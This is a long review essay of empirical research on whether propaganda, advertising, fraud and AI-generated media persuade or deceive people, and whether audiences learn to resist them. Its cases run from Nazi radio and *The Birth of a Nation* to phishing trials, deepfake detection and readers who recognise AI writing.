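Until 1929, German radio kept out of party politics and broadcast mostly concerts, plays and lectures. That year the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed for the First World War, and the government began using radio to defend itself and the republic. The government gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler had never been allowed on the radio before he became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of broadcasting. He then gave 16 radio speeches in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

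In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these changes to estimate the effect of the broadcasts. They calculated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They compared how the Nazi vote changed over five parliamentary elections in districts with better and worse reception. Transmitters stood near large cities, where people voted differently anyway, so the researchers adjusted for population, distance from a city, earlier votes and other factors. Reception made no significant difference to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio carried no politics, which makes it more believable that the later differences came from the programmes.

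Before the Nazis controlled German radio, they did worse where people could hear it. Adena and colleagues estimate that the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2%. By March 1933 the Nazis controlled the broadcasts, and radio raised their vote from an estimated 41.0% to 43.9%, about a quarter of their gain since November 1932. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings, so radio was only one of several reasons for their success.

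If four voters listened to each registered radio, the persuasion rates were 36.8% in 1930 and 9.8% in 1933. The two rates measure responses to different messages, so they don't show that the republic's broadcasters were almost four times as persuasive as Hitler. In 1930 the message was not to vote for extremists, so the only people left to convince were those who would otherwise have done so, and they could follow it by staying at home. In 1933 the message was to vote Nazi, and most Germans were still unconvinced. The choice of message matters just as much for a Russian television channel that opposed the government in the 1999 elections. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give it a persuasion rate of 10.2% for getting people to vote for the opposition, while Adena and colleagues cite 65% for getting them not to vote for the government's party.

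Elections reveal little about opinion when there is only one party, so for the later 1930s the researchers studied behaviour towards Jews. They counted anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and deportations before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. Signal strength had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, probably because the Nazi party organised those itself.

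Radio's effect varied with a town's history of anti-Semitism. As a sign of this history, Adena and colleagues used whether towns that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century had massacred Jews during the Black Death. In towns with a massacre, radio had roughly three times its average effect. In towns without one, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The researchers suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false learned from it how dangerous the regime was, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

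This backfire is less certain than the effect on votes. The data on medieval massacres come from a 2012 study by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in which two other economists, Guinnane and Hoffman, say they found "several econometric and historical errors." *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* defends the study. The evidence for the backfire depends mostly on these data, but the idea that propaganda worked best on people who already leaned towards it does not, because Adena and colleagues also found that radio did more harm in places that had voted for an anti-Semitic party in 1924. The backfire is also hard to reconcile with Coppock (2019), who argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction and by about the same amount. However, his evidence comes mainly from modern survey experiments, which don't involve decisions like whether to denounce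 a neighbour.

By March 1933 Germans had listened to radio for more than nine years and to political programmes for more than three. That experience was not enough to protect them from Nazi propaganda, and five weeks of Nazi broadcasts undid the effect of the earlier programmes. Experience may even have made listeners easier to persuade, if they had learned to trust a station and kept trusting it after the Nazis took control, but the voting figures cannot show whether this happened.

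### *The Birth of a Nation*

D. W. Griffith's 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* is set during the American Civil War and its aftermath. In it, the Ku Klux Klan saves white Southerners from Black men, whom the film depicts as savage and lustful. About 10 million Americans saw it in the first two years. The original Klan had died out in the 1870s. In November 1915, about nine months after the premiere, a preacher called William Simmons founded a new one and placed recruiting advertisements next to the film's showtimes in Atlanta newspapers.

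Viewers knew that the film was a drama, but many probably took it for accurate history. Griffith reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who could find a factual error. So the audience could understand the medium and still come away with false beliefs about the past.

*The Birth of a Nation* needed a full orchestra and special equipment, so companies took it from town to town for nearly five years. Ang's 2023 paper of the same name used newspaper advertisements to work out when the film reached each of 621 counties. In the month after it arrived, the rates of lynchings and race riots were both roughly four times the average. But both kinds of violence were rare, and only 15 of these counties had a lynching or a riot in the year after the film came. By the usual statistical test, a rise in lynchings this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, and the rise in riots about 30% of the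 time. Ang also assigned the counties random arrival dates 500 times. Only two of the 500 trials gave as large a rise in lynchings in the first month, but about 7% gave as large a rise in riots. The evidence is therefore suggestive for lynchings and weak for riots.

The film's longer-term effect is harder to estimate, because places that showed it may have differed in ways that also attracted the Klan. Ang therefore compared counties that had a theatre in 1914 with counties that did not. A theatre made a screening more likely, and if it had no other connection with the later Klan, any difference in Klan activity between these counties must come from the film. By this method, showing the film made a county 66 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930. The plain difference was 31 points, with chapters in 56% of the counties that showed the film and 25% of the others. Ang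 thinks the plain comparison understates the effect, partly because some screenings were never advertised and distributors chose wealthier places than the Klan did.

Counties with theatres might still have differed in other ways, such as having lively town centres where recruiters would find members. Kansas offers a check, because its governor banned the film until the mid-1920s. Counties there with theatres were no more likely to get a Klan chapter than counties without them, although Kansas is only one state. Ang also found no such effect for *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy that sold even more tickets, once he allowed for the overlap between the places that showed the two films.

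Ang uses state-level membership figures to estimate a persuasion rate of 18%, or about one new Klan member for every six white American-born men who saw the film. That rate would be very high for something as demanding as joining a secret society, and chance alone would produce a result as strong as the one it is based on about one time in ten. He found no effect on how people voted.

Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, calls Ang's analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and his claims misleading. He argues that historians had already explained why the Klan grew so fast between 1919 and 1924 and collapsed soon afterwards. The dates give this objection some force. The Klan had only five known chapters at the end of 1919, when the film's tour was over, and more than a thousand by 1925, after it had set up a recruiting department. Econ Journal Watch, which published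 the critique, invited Ang to reply in a later issue, but he does not appear to have done so.

The film certainly influenced how the new Klan looked. The first Klan had no standard white uniform and never burned crosses, and Simmons's Klan took both from the film. Its effect on the Klan's size is much less certain. *Reconciliation Narratives*, another study of the screenings, found that they made newspapers and other public language more patriotic and less divisive about the Civil War, and led more men to enlist in the army. The researchers connect these changes with the film's racism, since it gave white Northerners and Southerners a common enemy to unite against.

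### Radio in Rwanda and the United States

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Rwanda is very hilly, so one village might receive the station while another nearby could not. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared each village's reception with the number of its people later prosecuted for violence. He attributes the participation of about 51,000 of some 509,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10%, to the station.

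The station seems to have spread violence by word of mouth as well. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that it drew about 6,000 people into militia violence directly and another 16,000 through neighbouring villages. This would fit interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who listened to the radio and then recruited others face to face. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence, so radio reception alone does not explain the result.

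Some of what RTLM broadcast was true, including that the new government would not punish listeners for killing Tutsis or taking their property. According to Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, the station sometimes also told them where to find particular victims. Telling true statements from false ones would not have protected anyone from this kind of influence. Suspicion of one station also did not keep Rwandans from trusting a worse one. Yanagizawa-Drott reports that they distrusted the government's own station, Radio Rwanda, which had told them little about the civil war, but believed RTLM.

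Danning doubts the 10% estimate because it is based on where people could receive the station, without evidence that they listened. Adena and colleagues, by contrast, could check their signal estimates against radio subscriptions. Reception was also poor almost everywhere. In the median village it covered only a tenth of the area, and about a fifth of villages had none. Other researchers have struggled to find much connection between RTLM and participation in the genocide. When Danning used part of the data to predict violence in the rest, including radio reception did not improve the predictions. That result is less damaging than it sounds, because such a test could easily miss something that caused only a tenth of the violence. The lack of evidence about listening is a more serious problem. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about 90% of the participation had other causes.

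Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, was one of the most popular broadcasters in the United States in the 1930s, with tens of millions of listeners. He attacked President Franklin Roosevelt and later spread anti-Semitic and pro-fascist views. The economist Tianyi Wang compared places with better and worse reception of his programme. As Ang notes, Wang found that more pro-Nazi groups formed where people could hear it. Wang also found that Coughlin took votes away from Roosevelt, especially in counties with many Catholics, and that this effect lasted after he left the air. Coughlin had this influence even though Americans could choose among many stations and newspapers.

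### The witch-hunters' manual

The inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a guide to finding and prosecuting witches, in the 1480s, about thirty years after Gutenberg's Bible, and printers were still reissuing it in the seventeenth century. In 2024 the sociologists Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao compared the printing of such manuals with the dates of witch trials in 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679. Cities became more likely to hold trials after new editions appeared, and also copied their neighbours.

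Printers may have reissued the book because people were already worried about witches, so we can't be sure how many trials it caused. But the timing is evidence against the idea that audiences quickly learn to resist a new medium. The witch-hunts were worst around 1600, when Europeans had been reading printed books for well over a century. The people who used these manuals were mostly clergymen, lawyers and magistrates, who were better educated than almost anyone around them and whose job was to judge evidence.

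### Studies that found small effects

In a 2018 paper, the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert concluded that Hitler's speeches made hardly any difference to the Nazi vote. They gathered records of his public appearances from 1927 to 1933 and compared how the vote changed in places he visited and in similar places he did not. The one exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, which Hitler lost. That campaign was unusually short and one-sided.

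Election campaigns in the United States seem just as weak. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others, through methods such as home visits, phone calls and letters. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Some contacts made months before an election changed minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the change had disappeared by election day.

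Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential race, on about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by about 0.7 of a percentage point. The results varied little with the message, the sponsor or the viewer. Everyone in the treatment group was shown the advertisement, so if half already supported the candidate, the persuasion rate was about 1.4%, well below the usual rate for partisan news. Researchers now compare the persuasive effect of chatbots with that of such advertisements.

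These results agree with what researchers believed in the middle of the twentieth century. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters through the 1940 presidential campaign and found that very few changed sides. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, the idea of "minimal effects" then dominated the field for decades. Reviews of large numbers of experiments have also found that many advertisements for ordinary products had no detectable effect. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising from one market to another in the 1960s, sales rose both where it spent more and where it spent less.

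### Why some messages moved people and others did not

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. Radio added 2.9 percentage points to the Nazi vote in March 1933. Adena and colleagues call that modest for the election as a whole, but it means radio persuaded about one in ten of the listeners who could still be won over. The choice of measure doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because persuasion rates of 10% and 1.4% are still far apart, and a finding of no effect doesn't depend on the measure.

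Competition explains much of the rest. In an American presidential race, both sides advertise for months, and voters have seen so much already that one more advertisement makes little difference. The other side may also cancel out whatever effect it has. Before the vote of March 1933, the Nazis kept most of their rivals off the air. The one exception Selb and Munzert found was also a one-sided campaign, so the studies of Hitler's speeches and of Nazi radio contradict each other less than they first seem to. In Rwanda, radio was the only source of news for most people.

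How firmly people already hold a view also matters. By the autumn of an election year, most American voters have long known which party they prefer. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that independent television in Russia had its largest effect on people who knew less about politics and used fewer other sources. Campaigners who can hardly change anyone's choice of candidate can still persuade people to vote. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, home visits to encourage voting had a persuasion rate of about 16%. Few people feel strongly that they should not vote, and hardly anyone campaigns to persuade them not to.

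Neither explanation covers every case. Fox News and Coughlin both had rivals, yet both seem to have changed how some people voted. They reached the same people week after week, and many of Coughlin's listeners had reason to trust him because he was a priest. A political advertisement, by contrast, lasts half a minute and comes from someone who obviously wants votes.

So a small effect does not show that people have become good at resisting persuasion, because it may be small only because they hear from both sides. If they heard from only one side, the same voters might be much easier to persuade, as the Germans were.

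### Whether audiences learned

Few of these studies followed one audience long enough to show whether it learned anything. Most compare places a message reached with places it did not, rather than the same people's responses to similar propaganda several years apart. In Germany, the content changed while listeners were gaining experience. Adena and colleagues also sorted districts by whether people could hear the radio, not by how long they had been listening. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same voters repeatedly, but only during one campaign.

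Some effects faded, but this does not show that people learned to resist persuasion. In Texas in 2006, a candidate for governor let researchers choose at random where his television advertisements would run first. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but only for a short time. If viewers had simply forgotten them, they would be just as open to the next one.

Other effects lasted for years. Ang cites a 1931 study in which white schoolchildren became more prejudiced against Black people after watching *The Birth of a Nation*, and remained so. He also finds more white supremacist groups and hate crimes today in counties that showed the film before 1920. His county estimates use the same method that Kaestner rejects, so the same doubts apply. If they are right, the film continued to cause harm because its viewers founded organisations that recruited people who may never have seen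 it.

The clearest evidence that experience helps comes from yogurt advertising. When the new yogurt brand Yoplait 150 went on sale, one more television advertisement a week influenced households that had never bought it about as much as a 10-cent price cut. The effect was only about a fifth as large on households that had already tried it. But these households had learned about the yogurt rather than about advertising, so advertisements for the next new brand would presumably have worked on them just as well. They could also judge the yogurt by tasting it, while people have no such direct test for a claim about a foreign war or a distant minority.

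People sometimes take a source's bias into account. American newspapers moved voters when they endorsed a candidate from the party they usually opposed, but had no significant effect when they endorsed one from the party they usually supported. This response is reasonable, because a predictable endorsement tells readers very little. Evidence from the stock market is less encouraging. Analysts are more likely to recommend a company's shares when their own bank does business with that company, and the bias is large enough that investors would do best to ignore the advice. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study that used the size of trades to distinguish professional investors from small ones. The professionals ignored these recommendations to buy, while small investors followed them as readily as those from independent analysts.

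## What individuals learned about photographs, advertising and fraud

Premise 2 of the adaptation argument, that people soon learned from experience to judge a medium, is easier to test with photographs, advertisements and fraudulent emails than with old propaganda. Researchers can mix edited pictures with untouched ones and count people's mistakes, or send fake phishing messages to a hospital's staff for months and see who clicks. Most people in these studies knew that such deceptions existed but were not very good at recognising them. A few groups did much better, and most of them had learned under unusual conditions.

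### Edited photographs

In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) tested whether people could spot an edited picture. Photoshop had been on sale for 27 years, and the 707 volunteers were 26 years old on average, so a typical participant was younger than the program. Each volunteer looked at ten photographs of people in everyday scenes, five of which Nightingale had edited by whitening teeth and smoothing wrinkles, adding or deleting objects, distorting buildings, or turning shadows the wrong way. The volunteers had no time limit and spent an average of 44 seconds on each picture, far longer than most people look at a photograph on their phone.

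Participants correctly judged whether a photograph was genuine or edited 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They accepted 72% of the genuine photographs and caught 60% of the edited ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was 0.80, and they leaned slightly towards calling pictures genuine. When they thought a photograph was edited, they had to point to the edit on a grid of nine squares. They found 45% of the edits, while random clicking would have found 24%.

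In a second experiment, 659 people saw new photographs and had to look for an edit in every one, even if they thought there was none. They caught 65% of the edited pictures, slightly more than the first group, but accepted only 58% of the genuine ones, and their d′ was 0.56. Having to search may have made people more suspicious but no better at telling edited pictures from genuine ones. The comparison is rough, though, because the pictures were different too.

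Volunteers who took photographs every day or week did no better than those who seldom did, and neither did those with an interest in photography. Another result gives the adaptation argument some support. Volunteers who believed that more than 70% of the images around them were edited had a slightly higher d′, so they were not merely calling more pictures fake. The effect was small, and Nightingale and colleagues wanted to see it replicated. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are good at noticing edits may come to think that edits are common.

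Shadows and reflections can reveal a forged photograph because they follow the laws of physics and are hard to fake. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven experiments on whether people notice when they are wrong. People noticed larger errors more often than small ones but still missed many, perhaps because they rarely take in such details of a scene.

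Nobody gave the public the same test in 1990, so people may have improved since then. But a generation after Photoshop appeared, people who had been asked to look for edits still missed four in ten. The public did come to understand that images might be photoshopped, as Altman said, but that knowledge did little to help people decide which ones were.

### Pictures, voices and video made by AI

People do even worse with AI-generated media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people answered correctly about 55.5% of the time. The margin of error ran from about 49% to 62%, so people may be doing no better than guessing. Average accuracy was 62% for voices, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, but the margins of error are too wide to rank them reliably.

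Many of those experiments used generators now years out of date. In a newer experiment, reported in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão asked 165 people to distinguish real photographs from pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, and those who repeated the test hardly improved. Pavão had chosen difficult pictures, so people would probably do better with a random selection of AI images. *Can You Trust What You See?*, a 2026 paper on faked legal evidence, describes a study of landscapes, buildings and interiors in which viewers were moderately accurate overall but much worse with pictures from more advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to detect, since more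 can go wrong.

Spotting AI-generated images is hard to learn from experience because their flaws keep changing. In 2023 people told one another to count the fingers, since image generators often drew hands badly. Anyone who still relies on that advice may now accept a fake because its hands look right.

Deliberate training helps people somewhat in detecting deepfakes. Diel and colleagues found about 65% accuracy when people received training or other assistance. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection, and they warn against expecting too much from such efforts in practice. Somoray, Miller and Holmes, in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, call the results of such attempts mixed.

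An accuracy of 62% is also less useful outside the laboratory, where most pictures are genuine. Suppose 10 pictures in 1,000 are fake, and a viewer judges both fake and genuine pictures correctly 62% of the time. She will catch about six fakes and wrongly reject about 376 genuine pictures. When she calls a picture fake, she will be right less than 2% of the time, so she would do better to believe every picture or to ask someone who knows where the picture came from.

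### Advertising

People have had much more practice with advertising. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model to explain how people cope with it. A shopper listening to a salesman draws on what she knows about the product, about him, and about the motives and tactics of people who try to persuade others. Friestad and Wright call this last kind persuasion knowledge. People build it up from childhood, through their own experience and what others tell them.

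Friestad and Wright thought that recognising a tactic changes its meaning. A customer trying on a jacket may be pleased when a sales assistant says it suits her. Once she realises that he is paid by commission, she sees the remark as a sales technique and may trust him less. But she may still buy the jacket. In this model, people cope with persuasion by pursuing their own goals, and a shopper who wants a jacket has no reason to resist every attempt to sell her one.

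People can also have persuasion knowledge and not use it. In experiments that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published in 2000, people who watched a salesman flatter a customer were quicker to suspect his motives than people playing the customer, who had less attention to spare because they were busy with the conversation.

Advertising seems to sell less than it used to, as we would expect if consumers have learned to resist it. Economists measure its effect as an elasticity, the percentage rise in sales from a 1% rise in advertising. In a 1984 review, Gert Assmus, John Farley and Donald Lehmann found an average short-term elasticity of 0.22. In 2011 Raj Sethuraman, Gerard Tellis and Richard Briesch reviewed 751 estimates from 1960 to 2008 and found an average of 0.12, so 10% more advertising raised sales by about 1.2%. They also found that the effect had declined over time. Bradley Shapiro,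 Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman later studied television advertising for 288 American brands of packaged goods. The median elasticity was about 0.01, and for two-thirds of the brands they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

Learning may explain some of this decline, but there are other possible causes. Viewers see far more advertisements than they did in 1960, and they have more channels and more ways to skip the breaks. Many of the brands are old, so there is little left to tell people about them. Part of the decline may not be real, because early researchers used cruder methods and were more likely to publish large effects than small ones.

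Internet users learned to ignore banner advertisements. The first well-known one, which AT&T bought in October 1994, reportedly drew clicks from 44% of those who saw it, and typical rates soon fell well below 1%. The novelty wore off, and people discovered that the strip across the top of a page seldom held anything they wanted. By 1998 researchers were calling this "banner blindness". The adaptation depended on advertisements staying where people expected them.

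Advertisers responded with native advertisements, which are laid out like the news articles around them and usually carry a small label such as "sponsored content". Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed one to 242 people and then asked what they had read. Only 17 (7%) recognised it as advertising. Wojdynski and Michelle Amazeen later repeated the test with a larger sample of American adults, and again fewer than one in ten noticed. Those who did notice generally thought worse of what they had read, as Friestad and Wright would have predicted. The rest presumably knew just as much about advertising, but did not realise they were reading an advertisement.

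### Fraud

People have a stronger reason to learn about fraud, because they can lose their savings. Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023. The FBI's separate count of internet crime losses rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024.

These totals do not mean that people have become more gullible, because losses depend on how many attempts fraudsters make and how much they take each time, as well as how often they succeed. If fraudsters sent twice as many messages and people became a third less likely to fall for each one, total losses would still rise by a third. The Commission received about 2.6 million reports in both years, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Either fraud attempts succeeded more often, or fewer people reported the ones they had seen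 through.

Researchers can hold the number of attempts constant in an experiment. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. Phishing means sending a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy in order to get the reader to click a harmful link or give away a password. The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake message a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining the mistake. These pages either gave general advice or explained the particular message, and some added interactive questions. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

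Training made very little difference. Employees in the four training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. All staff also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had finished it in the past month were no safer than those who had last taken it more than a year before. An earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation found that this kind of training made people slightly more likely to click.

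The wording of the message mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a message about changes to the holiday policy. Training cut clicks on a warning about the employee's login account from 3.4% to about 1.1%, but the trained groups clicked on the holiday message about as often as the untrained group. Without a control group, the hospital could easily have seen fewer clicks in a month of unconvincing messages and concluded that its staff had improved.

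Ho and colleagues also show why repeated attempts help a criminal who needs only one password. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. That is roughly what we would expect if avoiding one message gave no protection against the next. If each employee had a 10% chance of clicking each month, 57% would have clicked at least once after eight months.

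The trial counted only clicks on fake messages, so it cannot show whether people got better at spotting fakes or just became more suspicious of all messages. Another experiment, which Ho and colleagues describe, suggests that suspicion may explain much of the small benefit. Employees who were only warned about the consequences of failing again did as well as employees who received training, so they probably needed the reminder more than the advice.

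### Readers who recognise AI writing

The clearest case of people learning to detect a new medium comes from a small group of freelancers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine people read newspaper and magazine articles and said whether a person or an AI had written them. Each AI article had the same headline as a human one and was about the same length. Four of the readers seldom or never used AI for writing, while the other five used it constantly for work such as editing and copywriting. Both groups felt confident. The four infrequent users identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled 52% of the human ones as AI, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.1). The five frequent users identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled only 4% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.2).

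The five then judged 240 more articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. They looked for words that AI models overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers mistook fancy vocabulary or a neutral tone for signs of AI, and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, when people make more.

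Russell and colleagues found their first expert by chance among five ordinary recruits, then hired four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well, so the researchers are unlikely to have just picked lucky guessers, but five experts is a small sample. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, a 2026 ACL paper, supports the finding with a larger group of 19 annotators, who worked in nine languages and averaged 87.6% accuracy.

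Most readers do far worse. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a 2026 paper on suspicious book reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or AI had written self-descriptions such as dating profiles. They were right 50 to 52% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people read news articles and could not reliably tell human from machine writing for any of six models. Professional knowledge is not enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a 2026 review of such studies, reports that German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI passages in academic writing, and that psychologists and spine surgeons could not tell the difference in texts from their own fields.

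The freelancers' skill may not carry over to the models of 2026. Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all from 2024, and the annotators in nine languages also worked with older systems. OpenAI released o1-pro while the study was under way, and one of the five experts, who had caught between 87% and 100% of the earlier AI articles, caught only 17% of the new model's. When the researchers told o1-pro to sound more human, that reader caught none. The reader had been treating informality as a sign of a human author, and the new model wrote informally. The other four adjusted, though all five became less confident on average.

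Newer models still leave traces in their writing that software can detect. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram both identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and almost never labelled human writing as AI-written. Claude Opus 5.5 could also identify which company's model had written a text in 98% of cases when the company was Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. So there are cues for people to learn, but they may be too faint for a reader to notice. No one seems to have repeated the freelancers' test with current models yet.

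Some people have already stopped relying on their own judgment to detect AI writing. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether an AI had written it, and was widely mocked. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months too early in asking an AI to judge this.

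Recognising AI writing is a different skill from recognising falsehood. An AI-written article may be accurate, and the freelancers did not have to say whether what they read was true.

### What people need to learn from experience

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle an old disagreement about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had studied experts who made confident but poor predictions. They agreed that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what is happening or will happen next, and people must have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and fire commanders have both. People who pick shares get plenty of practice, but the market offers few regular cues to learn. Anaesthetists soon see the effects of what they do, but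 radiologists may never hear whether a diagnosis was correct.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and the results seemed to confirm his skill. Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

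These conditions explain most of the results above. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts all day reads thousands of passages that she knows are AI-written, and the same words and habits recur for a year or two at a time. Russell and colleagues gave their freelancers no feedback, but the freelancers had already received it through their work. A person scrolling past edited photographs gets almost no feedback. Usually nobody tells her when she accepts a fake, and she is even less likely to find out when she wrongly dismisses a real picture.

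Phishing training gave prompt feedback, since the explanation appeared as soon as an employee clicked. But in a typical month only about one employee in ten clicked, and the others could not tell whether they had recognized the message as fake or just overlooked it. More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds. The cues were also unreliable, because a good forgery of an email about the holiday policy looks much like a real one.

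Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feedback in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 Czech speakers, many of them students, 17 pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which the person had written. Because each pair contained exactly one human passage, participants could not raise their scores by being more suspicious of every text. The half who were told after each answer whether it was right averaged 65.1% and improved during the test. The other half, who got feedback only at the end, averaged 55.4% and did not improve.

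Feedback also improved calibration. Among participants who received none, the most confident answers were the least accurate, and were right less than half the time. Many of these participants seem to have assumed that a human wrote whichever passage was easier to read, and they had no way of finding out that this was a bad rule. Participants who got feedback relied on the rule less, and were usually right when they felt sure.

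Participants who used AI more often did not score better in this experiment, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. This may be because Milička and colleagues asked how often participants worked with AI of any kind, and someone who uses a chatbot every day to fix spreadsheets gets little practice at reading its prose. The Czech passages were also only about 100 words long, while the freelancers read whole articles.

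The experiment shows that people can learn to spot AI writing when they have a teacher who always knows the right answer and the writing comes from a single model that never changes, but AI users rarely have either of these conditions.

### Vigilance and the presumption of honesty

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are born with good defences against deception, which would make learning matter less. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, evolution would have favoured those who ignored what they heard, and speakers would have had no reason to talk. So communication could survive only if listeners could reject much of what was bad for them. Mercier calls this ability open vigilance. People check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the arguments for it are good, and whether the speaker is competent and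 wants the same things as they do. When they are too tired or distracted to check, he thinks they fall back on their existing opinions rather than accept whatever they hear.

Many people hold absurd beliefs, but Mercier argues that they seldom act on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was the centre of a child abuse ring. One believer went there with a rifle, but most of the others did nothing or left the restaurant a bad review, which is not what we would expect from people who truly thought children were captive in the building. Mercier also cites evidence that election campaigns change few votes. The finding that Nazi radio did the most harm where anti-Semitism was already strong fits his argument, but the votes that the same broadcasts won in five weeks are harder for him to explain.

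The communication researcher Timothy Levine starts from the opposite observation, that people are very bad at spotting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people judged 54% of statements correctly. They believed 61% of the true ones and 53% of the lies, which is a d′ of only 0.2. Everyone has a lifetime of practice at this, yet even police officers and others who question people for a living did hardly any better. As with photographs, the cues are weak, and people seldom find out right away that someone has lied to them.

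According to Levine's truth-default theory, people assume others are honest unless something makes them doubt it, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. He considers this sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time, and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. A person who trusts by default is therefore usually right and avoids a lot of pointless checking. When Levine and his colleagues asked students how they had discovered a recent lie, fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. The rest had learned from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long afterwards.

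The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Mercier accepts that people cannot detect lies from a speaker's face, and thinks they are right to pay more attention to the speaker's interests and record. Levine's participants mostly heard strangers describe things about which the participants had no opinion, while Mercier is mostly concerned with attempts to change what people already believe. Someone may therefore resist changing her mind about politics but readily accept what a stranger tells her about a medicine she has never heard of.

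The AI researcher Beth Barnes applied the evolutionary argument to AI in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which she based largely on ideas from Carl Shulman. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from not being manipulated themselves. She would therefore be surprised if a short conversation with someone they did not trust could easily make people change something important. She adds that people have looked for an easy way to do this without much success. The CIA's MKUltra programme, which experimented with drugs and hypnosis during the Cold War, found no dependable method of mind control, and political canvassers change few votes.

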